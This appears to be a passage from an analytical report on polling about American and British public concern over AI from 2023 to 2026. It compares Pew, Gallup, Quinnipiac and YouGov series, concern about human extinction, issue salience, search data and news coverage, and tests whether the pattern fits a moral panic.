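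A change of method doesn't explain the pattern either. Pew surveyed its panel entirely online until mid-2024 and then added some telephone interviews. The jump came before that, and few of the interviews since have been by telephone. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) lists 181 out of 5,023.

### How the verdict depends on the end date

Gallup's polls through 2025, taken alone, suggest that concern about AI spiked and then faded. Bentley-Gallup (2023) surveyed 5,458 adults in May of that year, and 40% said AI did more harm than good. A year later the figure was 31%. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributed most of the drop to people over 30. The drop was about three times the margin of error on the change, so it was almost certainly real. Bentley-Gallup (2025) found 31% again and described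 concern as down sharply since 2023.

Then the figure rose to 39% in May 2026, in a survey of 3,270 adults. This almost cancelled the earlier fall.

Gallup's series also lacks a baseline, because it starts in May 2023. Pew's figures suggest that worry was rising around then, so Gallup's first reading may have been near the peak. The retention ratio can therefore be calculated only by assuming a baseline. If Gallup missed a rise as large as Pew's 14 points, the baseline would be 26%. Alternatively, the 31% recorded in 2024 and 2025 may have been the normal level.

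| If the series stops in | Pew | Gallup, assuming a baseline of 26% | Gallup, assuming a baseline of 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 2025 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The Gallup figures to 2025 show a complete fade if the baseline is 31%, or anything above 28%, because the ratio is then below a quarter, the threshold set out earlier. With the lower baseline, they show a partial fade. Adding one more year of data brings the ratio close to 0.9 with either baseline. The classification of Pew's series does not depend on the year it ends.

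A third possibility is that concern did not rise before May 2023 and was unusually low in 2024 and 2025. In January 2023, Monmouth found that 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, and Gallup's figure in May was 40%. These results would support that reading if the two questions measured the same thing, but Monmouth asked about a hypothetical future and Gallup about the present, so they don't form a single trend. The comparison is still a reason not to assume that 40% was a peak.

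Some volatility remains in Gallup's series after the 2026 reading. If the true baseline was about 31%, the series contains one complete outbreak of concern, followed by a second rise. If the baseline was in the twenties, the series shows a lasting concern that weakened for two years. Gallup's data can't establish which interpretation is right, but they do rule out the simple account of 2025, in which ChatGPT frightened Americans and they then got used to it.

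### A second rise since 2025

Quinnipiac, like Gallup, found a recent rise in concern. The share of respondents who said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The March poll reached 1,397 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to Bloomberg's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). The 11-point rise is too large to be sampling error unless the earlier poll was far less precise.

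Part of this rise came from people making up their minds. The share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%, a smaller increase than among all respondents.

Worry about jobs grew over the same period. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. In Gallup's polls, the share expecting fewer jobs within ten years stayed between 73% and 75% from 2023 to 2025, then rose to 79% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

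Quinnipiac has asked employed people over a longer period how concerned they are that AI will make their own jobs obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The early dip could be due to chance, but the later rise probably isn't. About seven in ten Americans expected fewer job opportunities in general, while fewer than a third of workers were worried about losing their own jobs to AI.

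Pew's main question is the exception. The overall figure rose only from 50% to 52% between June 2025 and June 2026, less than the combined margin of error. But worry rose among adults under 30 and fell among those aged 50 to 64.

The second rise seems to have levelled off for now. In the most recent Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, close to the 55% in March.

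Other polls from 2026 are single readings, so they show the level of concern but not whether it is rising or falling. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center (2026) also found majorities who thought AI was advancing too quickly. Objecting to the pace of AI is a milder complaint than saying it does more harm than good. A person can like a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly, which may be why the figure is higher than most of the others.

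### Why the pollsters disagree

In the spring of 2026, Gallup found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, while Quinnipiac found that 55% expected it to. The different answer options probably explain much of this gap. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac doesn't, so people must choose a side or decline to answer.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative views of AI than positive ones in all of them. Many people chose a middle answer when one was offered. Roser excluded polls of volunteer online panels because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

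The ratio of pessimists to optimists also depends on whether a poll offers a middle answer. In Pew's 2026 survey, the concerned outnumber the excited by almost six to one, and in Gallup's, people who see more harm outnumber those who see more good by more than four to one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, which offered no middle answer, the ratio was only 1.6 to one, even though the share of pessimists was the highest of the three. Without a middle answer, both shares are larger, but the share of optimists increases proportionally more. Many people who choose "equal" may therefore lean positive, and it would be a mistake to count them as worried.

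Pollsters can also overlook the middle group when they report results. The 2025 Bentley-Gallup report has a section headed "Americans continue to see AI as doing more harm than good", which is true only of the respondents who took a side. Only 31% of all respondents said AI does more harm, while 57% said it does equal amounts of harm and good.

Polls with other answer scales produce different figures. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) gave respondents a scale with degrees of positive and negative, and 47% expected the effects of AI on society to be mostly or entirely negative, 16% expected them to be positive, and 27% expected an equal mix. YouGov uses a volunteer panel of the kind Roser excluded, but its result is between Gallup's and Quinnipiac's, as might be expected from a scale with a middle answer and two degrees of pessimism.

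The interview method seems to affect the results less than the answer options do. Monmouth polled by telephone and Gallup by web, but both offered three answers, and in the first half of 2023 they got 41% and 40%. Quinnipiac also polls by telephone and gets much higher figures. The match between Monmouth and Gallup could be partly luck, because their polls were more than three months apart while opinion was shifting.

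Gallup's figure fell between 2023 and 2024 while Pew's held steady, likely because their questions measure different things. Pew asks how people feel about the increased use of AI, while Gallup asks what they think AI does. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, found it harmless and still disliked the direction things were going could have left Gallup's pessimistic group while staying in Pew's. This explanation is a guess, and checking it would require asking the same people both questions. Polling method can't explain the difference, because both pollsters recruit their panels at random, survey them mostly online and offer a middle answer.

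If this is correct, Pew's question is closer to the sociologists' idea of concern, which is more about worry than about weighing harms against benefits. Gallup's question is closer to measuring a judgement about the technology, which people might revise as they use it. Neither question measures how strongly people feel. On that, Roser cites an October 2026 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, in which 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Most people who worry about AI are not alarmed by it.

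### Scores for general concern

General concern meets the first criterion. The clearest evidence is the 14-point rise in Pew's figure between December 2022 and August 2023. Gallup and Quinnipiac also recorded increases between 2025 and 2026. The rise was moderate by the standards of a moral panic, and concern was already high before it, with around four in ten Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good. The evidence is much better for the years since 2021 than for 2015 to 2020.

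General concern does not meet the volatility criterion, which requires a sudden rise and then a decline. Concern rose suddenly in 2023 but did not subside. Pew's figure has held steady for almost three years, long enough to count as a plateau. The best evidence of a decline is Gallup's dip in 2024 and 2025. That evidence would be stronger if Gallup had asked the question before May 2023, or if Pew had found a similar dip.

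These questions all measure attitudes, so the score leaves open whether AI's salience has spiked.

The second rise is too recent to score. Quinnipiac's figure rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, and six months is too short to tell a plateau from the top of a spike. If the figure fell to 46% or lower by early 2029, more than three quarters of the increase would have gone, and the episode would count as a fade.

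## Polls that ask about human extinction

Extinction is the AI fear most likely to have spiked, because it was suddenly in the news in spring 2023, when the open letter on pausing AI training and the statement on extinction risk came out. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans one question on the subject and Britons another.

### The American question

YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table adds together those who answered "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

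| Date | Sample | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

YouGov (2023) took the first reading less than two weeks after the pause letter. The extinction question followed one that mentioned the letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics complained that this had primed people to be worried. Within days, YouGov ran a second poll in response. It moved the pause question to the end, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions doesn't seem to have mattered much.

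Concern fell ten points, to 36%, in the 20 months to December 2024 (Nanji, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*), then rose nine points over the next 16 months. Both changes are larger than sampling error, which is about four points for the fall and five and a half for the rise. YouGov (2025) highlighted the increase from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, which is only just outside the margin of error.

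In YouGov's polls, the share of respondents who were not at all concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 17% in April 2023 to 23% that November, then fell to 16% by spring 2026. The share who were very concerned was 19% at the start of the series and 18% at the end.

Greater familiarity with AI can't easily explain the fall. In the second April 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If new users had been as concerned as earlier ones, the spread of chatbots should have raised the overall share of people who were concerned. Either the new users were less concerned or some people changed their minds.

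The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good also dipped in 2024 and 2025 and then recovered. Gallup, unlike YouGov, recruits its panel at random, so a quirk of one panel is unlikely to have caused both dips. The recovery also extended beyond concern about extinction. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would have negative effects on society rose from 34% to 47%, a bigger increase than the one in extinction concern.

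YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from around September 2026, reports concern among 61% of liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, compared with 45% in 2023. Unless moderates had become much less concerned, the national figure was by then higher than in 2023.

### The missing baseline

YouGov's American series, like Gallup's, has no baseline for the retention ratio, because it starts in April 2023, when the alarm may have been near its height. Monmouth's earlier polls can't provide one, because Monmouth asked whether thinking machines "could eventually pose a threat", which is easier to agree with than the claim that AI will end the human race.

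It is still possible to work out what the ratio would be for different baselines.

| Assumed baseline | Rise to 46% | Ratio, December 2024 | Ratio, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 points | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 16 points | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 35% | 11 points | 0.09 | 0.91 |

If 46% was the peak, no baseline gives both a large rise in 2023 and a complete fade by December 2024. The December 2024 figure counts as a fade only if the baseline was about 33% or higher, in which case the rise was at most 13 points. That is small compared with the drug panic, though the drug panic was a rise in salience, which swings more widely. A lower baseline makes the 2023 rise larger, but it also means that more of the rise remained in December 2024.

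YouGov may have missed the peak in Americans' concern, because it has no American reading between April and November 2023 and the statement on extinction came out in May. With a baseline of 30%, a missed peak above 54% would make the drop large enough to count as a fade. With a baseline of 20%, the missed peak would have to be above 84%, which is hard to believe.

### The British question

The British series does have a baseline. YouGov asks Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov (2023) reported that 5% picked "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, but 17% did in mid-2023. The 2023 poll took place within weeks of the statement on extinction, and AI was the only listed cause whose share had risen since the previous year.

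The ten-point rise is far larger than sampling error and is the clearest evidence that concern about extinction jumped. It is unclear whether the rise lasted, because the three readings end in mid-2023, close to the likely peak. Against the 7% baseline, a later figure of 15% or more would count as a plateau, and 9% or less as a fade.

The closest substitute for a later British poll is YouGov (2025), which asked 1,128 Americans the same question in August 2025. Two years after the headlines, 16% chose AI, which is close to the British peak, but Americans may have started from a different level.

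Other British polls suggest that the worry didn't disappear. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of public warnings in 2026. Neither poll is comparable with the 17% figure.

Such jumps can last for more than a year. In January 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war, another item on the list. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, YouGov found 61%, while the figures for every other cause barely changed. By mid-2023 the figure was 55%, so two thirds of the rise remained, though the war was still going on. Frightening events don't always change the answers this much. The share choosing a pandemic was 27% in 2016 and 30% in January 2022, almost two years into the COVID-19 pandemic.

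Even at 17%, AI was far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). More Britons now named AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime was still around one in ten. When YouGov asked what first came to mind about AI, 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential and 52% mentioned its everyday effects, such as those on jobs.

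Support for government planning rose more. In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 37 points since 2016. YouGov had already found 43% support in early 2022, so much of the increase came before ChatGPT and the rise looks more gradual than sudden.

Support for a plan is also weak evidence of fear, because respondents give up nothing by expressing it. In the 2022 survey, 72% wanted plans for the bees dying out, although only 16% thought this a likely cause of human extinction. In 2023, support for AI plans was about the same as for plans covering meteorites (62%) and volcanoes and tsunamis (64%). Nuclear threats, pandemics and climate change all scored above 80%.

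### How wording drives the figures

In April 2023, Americans appeared to be either very worried about extinction or hardly worried at all, depending on the question.

| Question, April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| At least somewhat likely that AI will end the human race, with no time limit | YouGov | 44% |
| At least moderately likely that AI will cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
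| At least moderately likely that AI will cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

The last three figures come from a poll of 2,444 adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), which designed it partly as a check on YouGov. Rethink Priorities objected that "how concerned" can mean several things. Some people may be reporting how probable they think extinction is, some how bad it would be, and others how anxious they feel. A person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably answer "very concerned", because everyone would die.

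That objection is correct in principle, and YouGov's own data show that people's concern about a threat can differ from how likely they think it is. In the second April poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Of the nine possible causes of extinction, AI ranked fifth for concern and seventh for likelihood.

For AI, however, the two totals were almost the same, at 46% and 44%. Replacing "concerned" with "likely" therefore explains very little of the gap between YouGov and Rethink Priorities. The time limit probably matters more. YouGov's question covered the whole future of the species, and Rethink Priorities' figure more than doubled when the limit went from 10 years to 50. The answer options also differed, and "somewhat likely" is arguably a weaker claim than "moderately likely".

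The samples may have differed too. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and adjusted the results to match the population. It found that 48% expected more good than harm from AI, whereas Monmouth had found 9% three months earlier. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth might have frightened people by mentioning computers that think for themselves. Still, Rethink Priorities' respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, so its extinction figures could be too low.

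People might also hide their real opinion for fear of looking unhinged or naive. To test this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly higher than the 9% who said they did. That could mean that a few people hid their concern, or that people overestimate how worried others are.

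Polls that ask for a number give different results again. In earlier American research that Rethink Priorities (2024) cites, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, so about half the respondents gave a figure at least that high. Most people would consider a 15% chance of a plane crashing alarming, yet someone who gives that estimate for extinction can also truthfully tell a pollster that extinction isn't likely.

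At the other extreme, some pollsters ask only whether AI *could* be a threat. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. That is 28 points above YouGov's figure from the spring. Some of the difference may be a real increase, because Quinnipiac polled after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. But "could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "will cause the end", and a single poll isn't enough to separate the two effects.

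Headlines add to the confusion. In the same month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of poll respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which appears to cover the same poll, described this as fear. Landymore (2026), who credited the poll to Politico, used a stronger headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified, and anyone who compared that headline with YouGov's 45% from April would infer a panic that the polls haven't measured.

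In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, though nearly all of that 27% left AI out of their top two issues. The share is lower than the 44% YouGov found in 2023, but the two polls differ in wording and population, so the gap isn't evidence of a decline.

### Agreement with any threat on the list

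People who say they are concerned about AI ending humanity often say the same about other things. In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, two thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war. Pandemics and climate change each concerned just over half, and asteroids concerned 37%. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes in the poll.

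Naming a threat seems to be enough to raise concern about it. YouGov first asked people about human extinction without mentioning any cause, and 43% said they were concerned. When it then asked about extinction by nuclear weapons, 66% were concerned, although anyone worried about that ought to be worried about extinction in general. YouGov called this a case of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A kinder explanation is that many people hadn't thought of nuclear war until the pollster mentioned it.

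Two YouGov polls from 2026 may show the same effect with AI. In February and March, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI would. The figure for AI should have been lower, since AI is only one technology, but the difference is within sampling error.

Some people also appear to agree with whatever a survey suggests, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll described by Android Central (2025), most Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, and 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, more than a tenth of the sample must have agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, since AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but it is doubtful that so many people had that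 scenario in mind.

In August 2025, when Americans could pick only three causes of human extinction, 16% chose AI and 2% chose alien invasion. In the question about concern, the figures were 46% and 25%. So AI was named less than twice as often as alien invasion in the question about concern, but eight times as often when people had to choose. Some of the 46% was probably easy agreement, but a sizeable minority take the threat from AI seriously even when they have to pick it over others.

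When respondents agree too easily with a poll's statement, this distorts the measured level of concern more than the trend. If it adds the same ten points to every result, the differences between results stay the same, and so does the retention ratio. The American fall and rebound can therefore be real even if 46% overstates how many people were worried in 2023.

People can tell a pollster they are concerned about AI without thinking about it much. Rethink Priorities asked separately how much people worried in daily life about any negative effects of AI, and 72% said little or not at all. Those who did worry tended to expect AI to do more harm than good overall. Everyday worry was less closely linked to expecting extinction within 50 years.

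### Scores for extinction concern

Concern about extinction meets the first criterion, mainly because of the British rise from 7% to 17%. The American rebound from 36% to 45% is a second increase, and it has the advantage of a known starting point. Both increases are moderate, and even in 2023 five out of six Britons did not include AI in their list of three.

On volatility, the American series comes closer to a panic than any of the series on general concern except Gallup's, but it doesn't meet the criterion. In December 2024 there was a fair case that the alarm of 2023 was fading. By the spring of 2026, however, concern was within a point of its level three years earlier, which doesn't fit a single spike and fade. The series could still show two short outbreaks if the baseline was in the mid-thirties or if YouGov missed a much higher peak in the summer of 2023. A lasting concern that weakened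 in 2024 is the better reading because it requires neither assumption. The British series can't be scored for volatility without a reading after 2023.

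## How much priority and attention people give AI risk

The rise and fall of the drug panic was a change in how much priority people gave to drugs as an issue. The closest equivalents for AI are poll questions in which people name AI without being prompted or choose it over other issues. Polls that ask people how they feel about AI are not a fair comparison, because they don't measure priority.

### AI as the country's most important problem

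Gallup still regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. Gallup sorts the answers into categories, but it has no category for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which presumably also covers complaints about social media and phones.

Hardly anyone gives such an answer. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,200 adults in July, the share was below 0.5%, or fewer than six people. The running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows no share above 1% through September. The share was also below 0.5% in each of the nine months from July 2024, according to two earlier releases (Gallup, January 2025; Gallup, March 2025).

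The question picks up sudden changes in other issues, as the results for 2026 show.

| Named as the most important problem, 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of computers/technology | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% |
| War in the Middle East | 1% | <0.5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
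| Unemployment/jobs | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Drugs | 1% | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | 1% | <0.5% |

Mentions of immigration doubled in a month and returned to their earlier level within three more. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing to 8% in two months, then fell by more than half by July. Mentions of technology never changed by more than a rounding error. Americans now mention it about as often as drugs, which few of them bring up any more.

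Some worry about AI may be counted in other categories. A person who expects to lose a job to software might say "jobs", but no more than 3% of respondents named unemployment for any reason in any of these months. Gallup's category for other non-economic problems reached 9% in February and could include a few more people worried about AI. Even a generous estimate of the total would be a small fraction of the 64% who once named drugs.

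Forecasters did not expect much more. The Metaculus forecasting question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, from a survey about AI progress in 2025, had an estimate of 1.15% for the end of that year. The priority is also low outside the United States. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), the leading concerns across 107 countries and areas were the economy, work, governance and safety.

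These American readings begin more than a year after the open letters of spring 2023, so they would have missed a brief rise then. Any such rise was probably small. In Gallup's drug series, about 15% of the rise remained 18 months after the peak. If concern about technology had started near zero and faded at that rate, a figure below 0.5% in July 2024 would mean it had peaked at no more than about 3%. A faster fade would allow a higher peak, but nothing in the later figures suggests one.

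AI does not meet the concern criterion in the months these readings cover, if concern is measured by salience. Volatility cannot be tested either, because salience did not rise.

### AI as an election issue

Polls that offer a list of issues produce slightly higher figures, because the list reminds people that AI is an option. The magazine The Argument polled registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and Jain reports that only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, although 27% thought extinction from AI was likely.

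A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI that high. So roughly two thirds of the voters who gave AI priority did not think extinction likely and must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

The poll's headline describes the 25% as people who "don't care". That goes too far, since a voter with only two choices may pick the cost of living and healthcare and still care about a third issue. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) shows how low the figures from such questions can be. In May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts said AI should be the top priority for Congress. The figure for housing was also 1%, which probably doesn't mean that voters don't care about housing.

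The result was similar in July, when registered voters answered an open-ended question about what they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Economic issues came first with 29%, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

The order had not changed much by the autumn. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). In the AP Voter Poll on election day, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026).

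Few senior congressional staff had expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% included AI or data centres among the three issues they predicted would matter most to voters in November, and 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

Voters did have strong opinions about one local effect of AI, the building of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities opposed building them in their own communities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes another poll, in which 72% opposed having an AI data centre nearby. Like the polls on extinction, these polls measure attitudes and don't prove that people give the issue high priority.

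AI's low ranking may partly reflect what the parties offer. In the July survey by Daniller and colleagues, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 policy areas. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. Voters who see no useful difference between the candidates on AI have little reason to vote on it, however much it worries them. This can't explain Gallup's results, though, because Gallup asks about the country's problems, not about votes.

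### What people think of first

Most people don't think first of catastrophe, even when a pollster has already brought up AI. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 17% of Britons thought first of AI's apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of its everyday effects.

The 17% result is more telling because YouGov reported it soon after the statement on extinction risk, when the British press was covering the idea widely. If that coverage had come to dominate how people thought about AI, the effect should have been visible then. But the question was asked only once, so there is no way to tell whether 17% was a sharp increase.

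### Searches about extinction

Search data can show when people look for information without a pollster prompting them. The usual source is Google Trends, which gives relative figures, not search counts. It calculates a term's share of all searches in a given place and period, sets the highest point on the chart to 100, and scales the other points to match. A drop from 100 to 10 could mean a fall from 1,000,000 daily searches to 100,000, or from 1,000 to 100.

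Researchers can still calculate a retention ratio, because multiplying the baseline, peak and later value by the same number does not change it. But Google Trends rounds to whole numbers, so when a chart compares a rare term with a popular one, the rare term may show only zeros and ones, and a real spike in it can be lost.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how to communicate AI risk, found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed "extremely low" despite the pause letter, the statement on extinction risk and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. It gives no figures for a peak or a decline. Because the search-trend data are relative, "extremely low" could partly reflect the terms the researchers used for comparison.

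Measured only against itself, search interest in existential risk from AI rose quickly in spring 2023, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 model and the two open letters, and had fallen back by the end of the year. It looks more like a panic than any other measure of public reaction to extinction risk.

Search interest is also one of the weakest measures of worry. People search for things because they are frightened, curious, amused or writing an essay. Searches for a solar eclipse also rise and fall sharply, without any panic. Someone who looked up the extinction statement in June 2023 had no need to look it up again in December, even if they were still worried. The decline therefore shows that the news had become old, which is compatible with YouGov's finding that almost as many Americans were concerned about extinction that November as in April.

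A different AI story had more effect on searches about policy. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of teenager Adam Raine. Their paper came out in November, too early to show whether the interest lasted.

### Why extinction warnings have not mobilised the public

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

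Nuclear weapons don't fit the first of these reasons well, because they also threaten everyone with death, yet campaigns against them attracted mass support. In a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced opinion, the paper attributes this to people having seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and to many having lived through the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it supports the third reason and weakens the first. If people could face the thought of nuclear death because it was familiar, unfamiliarity is a bigger obstacle than fear of dying.

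The paper also includes an experiment in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

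This kind of test ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all of them work. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could strongly affect the theme's average. For example, a message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health. Respondents also only chose between sentences, which is very different from going to a protest or writing to a politician.

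The researchers work in campaigning, communication and policy. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, whose polling they use, and the others are at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want to make AI a political priority by campaigning on jobs and children, which makes them claims-makers in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense. They have an interest in showing that their strategy is needed. But they accept that extinction is a real risk, so they had no obvious wish to find that warnings about it have little effect.

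Trippenbach and colleagues also cite evidence consistent with the American polls. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that AI's risks to society had relatively low salience. So the low priority seems to predate ChatGPT and to have persisted despite the publicity since.

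### Shallow concern or a distant risk

Many people say they are worried about AI, but few make it a priority. One of two common explanations is that the concern is shallow for now but could grow suddenly. In a discussion of The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make people give the issue more priority. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it.

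The comparison is limited because the end of *Roe* was a single legal decision with immediate effects, and the two sides had spent decades organising around it. AI has no such history, and most Americans don't associate either party with a position on AI that they like. After a crisis, people might be confused about what to demand before a movement formed.

The other explanation is that people see the risk as real but far away, and deal with more immediate problems first. This fits the polls in which far fewer people expected extinction within ten years than within fifty. It also fits the opposition to local data centres and the searches that followed the news about Adam Raine, because both concerned AI's effects closer to people's everyday lives. On this view, people can consistently worry about extinction and vote on the price of groceries.

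The second explanation is better supported for now, but it doesn't contradict the first. People who have put a distant risk out of mind might react very quickly if it came closer. Warnings about rogue AI agents don't seem to have been enough to cause that reaction. In September 2026, after the warnings had been widely reported, Gallup still found that no more than 1% of Americans named technology as the top problem. An accident that killed people would be a much harder test of whether attention stays low. Low attention now doesn't rule out a panic later, since only 2% of Americans named drugs as the top problem in January 1985, and Gallup's figure reached 63% less than five years later.

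## What news coverage shows and whether it moves opinion

Few Americans name AI as the country's biggest problem, but journalists have written about it a great deal. Studies of this coverage measure its volume, meaning how many stories mention AI, and its tone, meaning whether those stories present AI as a benefit or a danger. Volume can rise just because companies release new products. If the press were spreading a panic, the share of stories that are alarming should also grow.

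### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and mid-2016. They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic about AI's future and marked any specific hopes or fears it expressed, such as better healthcare or humans losing control of AI.

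The share of articles that discussed AI fell from 1987 to a low in 1995, then rose sharply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds became much more common after 2009, so readers saw many more of each in 2016 than in 2005.

The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. The workers flagged only 231 such mentions in thirty years, and a single worker's vote was enough to count one. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different topic, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the flagged paragraphs had been flagged by mistake. But a constant error rate would not create a rising trend, so the increase is probably real.

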